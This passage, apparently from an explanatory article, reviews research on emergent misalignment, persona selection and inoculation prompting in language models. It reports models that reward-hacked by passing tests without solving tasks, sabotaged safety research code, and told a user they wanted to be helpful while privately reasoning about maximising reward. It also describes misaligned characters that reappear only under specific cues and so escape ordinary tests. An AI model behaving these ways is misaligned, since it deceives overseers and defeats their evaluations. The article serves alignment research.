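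Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant that is malicious about Python but ethical about everything else would be a very odd character with little precedent in the training text, so a generally bad character is more probable. The same reasoning applies to an experiment in which Evans and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics.

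Models' internal states also provide evidence. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on narrow misbehaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less misaligned.

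These results favour a selected character over a reward-seeker. But the researchers trained the models to imitate examples, with no reward to seek, so the results show how models generalise from behaviour rather than what long reinforcement learning produces. The choice of character can also be hard to explain. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became somewhat misaligned.

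### When a model learns to cheat for reward

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that passes the given tests but fails on anything else. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to do this in a realistic reinforcement learning setup, and the cheating led to wider misbehaviour. Evans told Qureshi that the model tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers had it work on the code. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

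That reasoning is weak evidence that the model is a reward-seeker, even though it describes one if taken literally, because models also repeat familiar stories about AI. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal. The paperclip maximiser is a stock character in writing about AI, and an AI that wants only reward could be another.

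A better test is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, which changes what the cheating implies but leaves the reward alone. If the model simply seeks reward, this permission shouldn't make it less of a reward-seeker. If training selects a character, the permission matters, because an honest assistant can use a shortcut the user has allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that the Anthropic team tried this and that the wider misalignment fell substantially. This is evidence that the misalignment spreads because training selects a character, though it doesn't explain what motivates the cheating itself. Evans also thinks that most sophisticated planning in current models comes from characters, but he suspects that the motive behind reward hacking may not be fully part of the assistant's character.

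### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues generalize these findings into the persona selection model. On this account, later training selects one of the base model's many characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply in that situation.

There is evidence that a model trained on reward still predicts an author. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Outside a chat, trained models also still behave much like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it treated them as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

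A stronger version of the account treats all fine-tuning as conditioning, with each training example as evidence about the author. That would make the RLHF conditioning hypothesis true almost by definition. Marks and colleagues think this version goes somewhat too far. The coin test is one problem for it. Another is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, even though the text contained no assistant or user.

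They also describe a possibility between a pure predictor and an agent behind a mask. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever the user seems bored. The switching would serve to keep the user's attention even though none of the characters wanted to, so anyone who examined a single character would miss the goal. Here the reward selects both the characters and a rule for choosing between them, which the RLHF conditioning hypothesis doesn't obviously allow for.

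Later training may not keep relying on characters. Networks that learned Go and chess purely from rewards became very good at pursuing a goal without human characters to copy, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they used to. Marks and colleagues expect this to weaken one argument for their account, which is that later training mostly brings out what the base model already contains. But they didn't find that the account had become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when the use of reinforcement learning grew substantially.

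### Inoculation prompting

If training selects a character based on what the examples imply, developers can change which character it selects by changing the prompts that accompany the examples. Inoculation prompting adds a description of the unwanted behaviour to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards. This combines the two methods compared here, because the description changes what the model learns from the same data or rewards.

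Tan and colleagues first tested inoculation on two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the sentence to the Spanish half only, the model reliably used French.

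They then tried it on insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes, each of which had caused emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The researchers suggest that the prompt works by making the examples less surprising. If a model gives an unwanted habit a probability of 1%, the training penalty for an example of it is about 4.6. If the prompt raises the probability to 95%, the penalty is only 0.05, which leaves little pressure to change the model's general behaviour. To test this, they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

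In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen 2 on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Four of the training prompts asked for this cheating. With two of those four, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example cheated. It had presumably learned from those examples to follow instructions and write proper code.

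In the other settings, inoculation reduced flattery about math answers, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and insults in replies to Reddit posts. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. In a prompt that told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

If the explanation based on surprise is right, prompts that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated, in four cases. But none of their prompts made the untrained Qwen base model cheat, and some still inoculated it well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out misalignment often fail to do so, possibly because the untrained model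 refuses. An instruction to play a villainous adviser worked better. Making the behaviour less surprising therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### The changed prompt

An inoculated model is used with a different prompt from the one it was trained with. It might have learned the bad behaviour but associated it with the training prompt, so the behaviour seems to disappear when that prompt is removed. Any fixed sentence in the training prompts could have this effect, even one unrelated to the behaviour.

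Controls show that this isn't the whole effect. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as not writing any code in C#, and these did much worse than prompts that asked for cheating. Tan and colleagues compared a prompt stating that the model's code often has a subtle error with a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors, and only the first reduced misalignment. However, attempts to repeat such experiments in other settings have found that irrelevant sentences sometimes suppress a habit too. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that no fixed sentence can act as a cue, often brings back the wanted habit along with some of the unwanted one. The share of the benefit that comes from the changed prompt seems to vary between settings, and nobody has measured it in general.

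Dubiński and colleagues show why this matters for safety. They trained GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, using a special answer format that brought out the Hitler character. When asked in that format, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a method called inoculation. Four of these models never gave their name as Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. But the rate in the successfully inoculated models rose to nearly 100% when the training instruction was put back in the prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the character back in many cases.

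The same thing happened with insecure code that users had requested for teaching, although training on it had seemed safe in the original tests. GPT-4.1 models trained on this code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers put the questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

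Other remedies also left some misalignment. Models trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations seemed safe in ordinary tests, but the GPT-4o version gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python program. Training GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations reduced the rate under that prompt to 0.41%.

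These findings still support the view that training selects characters, but they suggest that it can select several, each tied to its own cues. A model can be helpful in one context and malicious in another without planning to deceive its testers. The effect on testers is still much like deception, because ordinary questions reveal only the helpful character.

Reinforcement learning may leave fewer traces, because the model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, which either it or another model had written under the inoculation prompt. With the exact training prompt restored, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Prompts that resembled or contradicted the training prompt had no effect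 on the model trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training examples reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.
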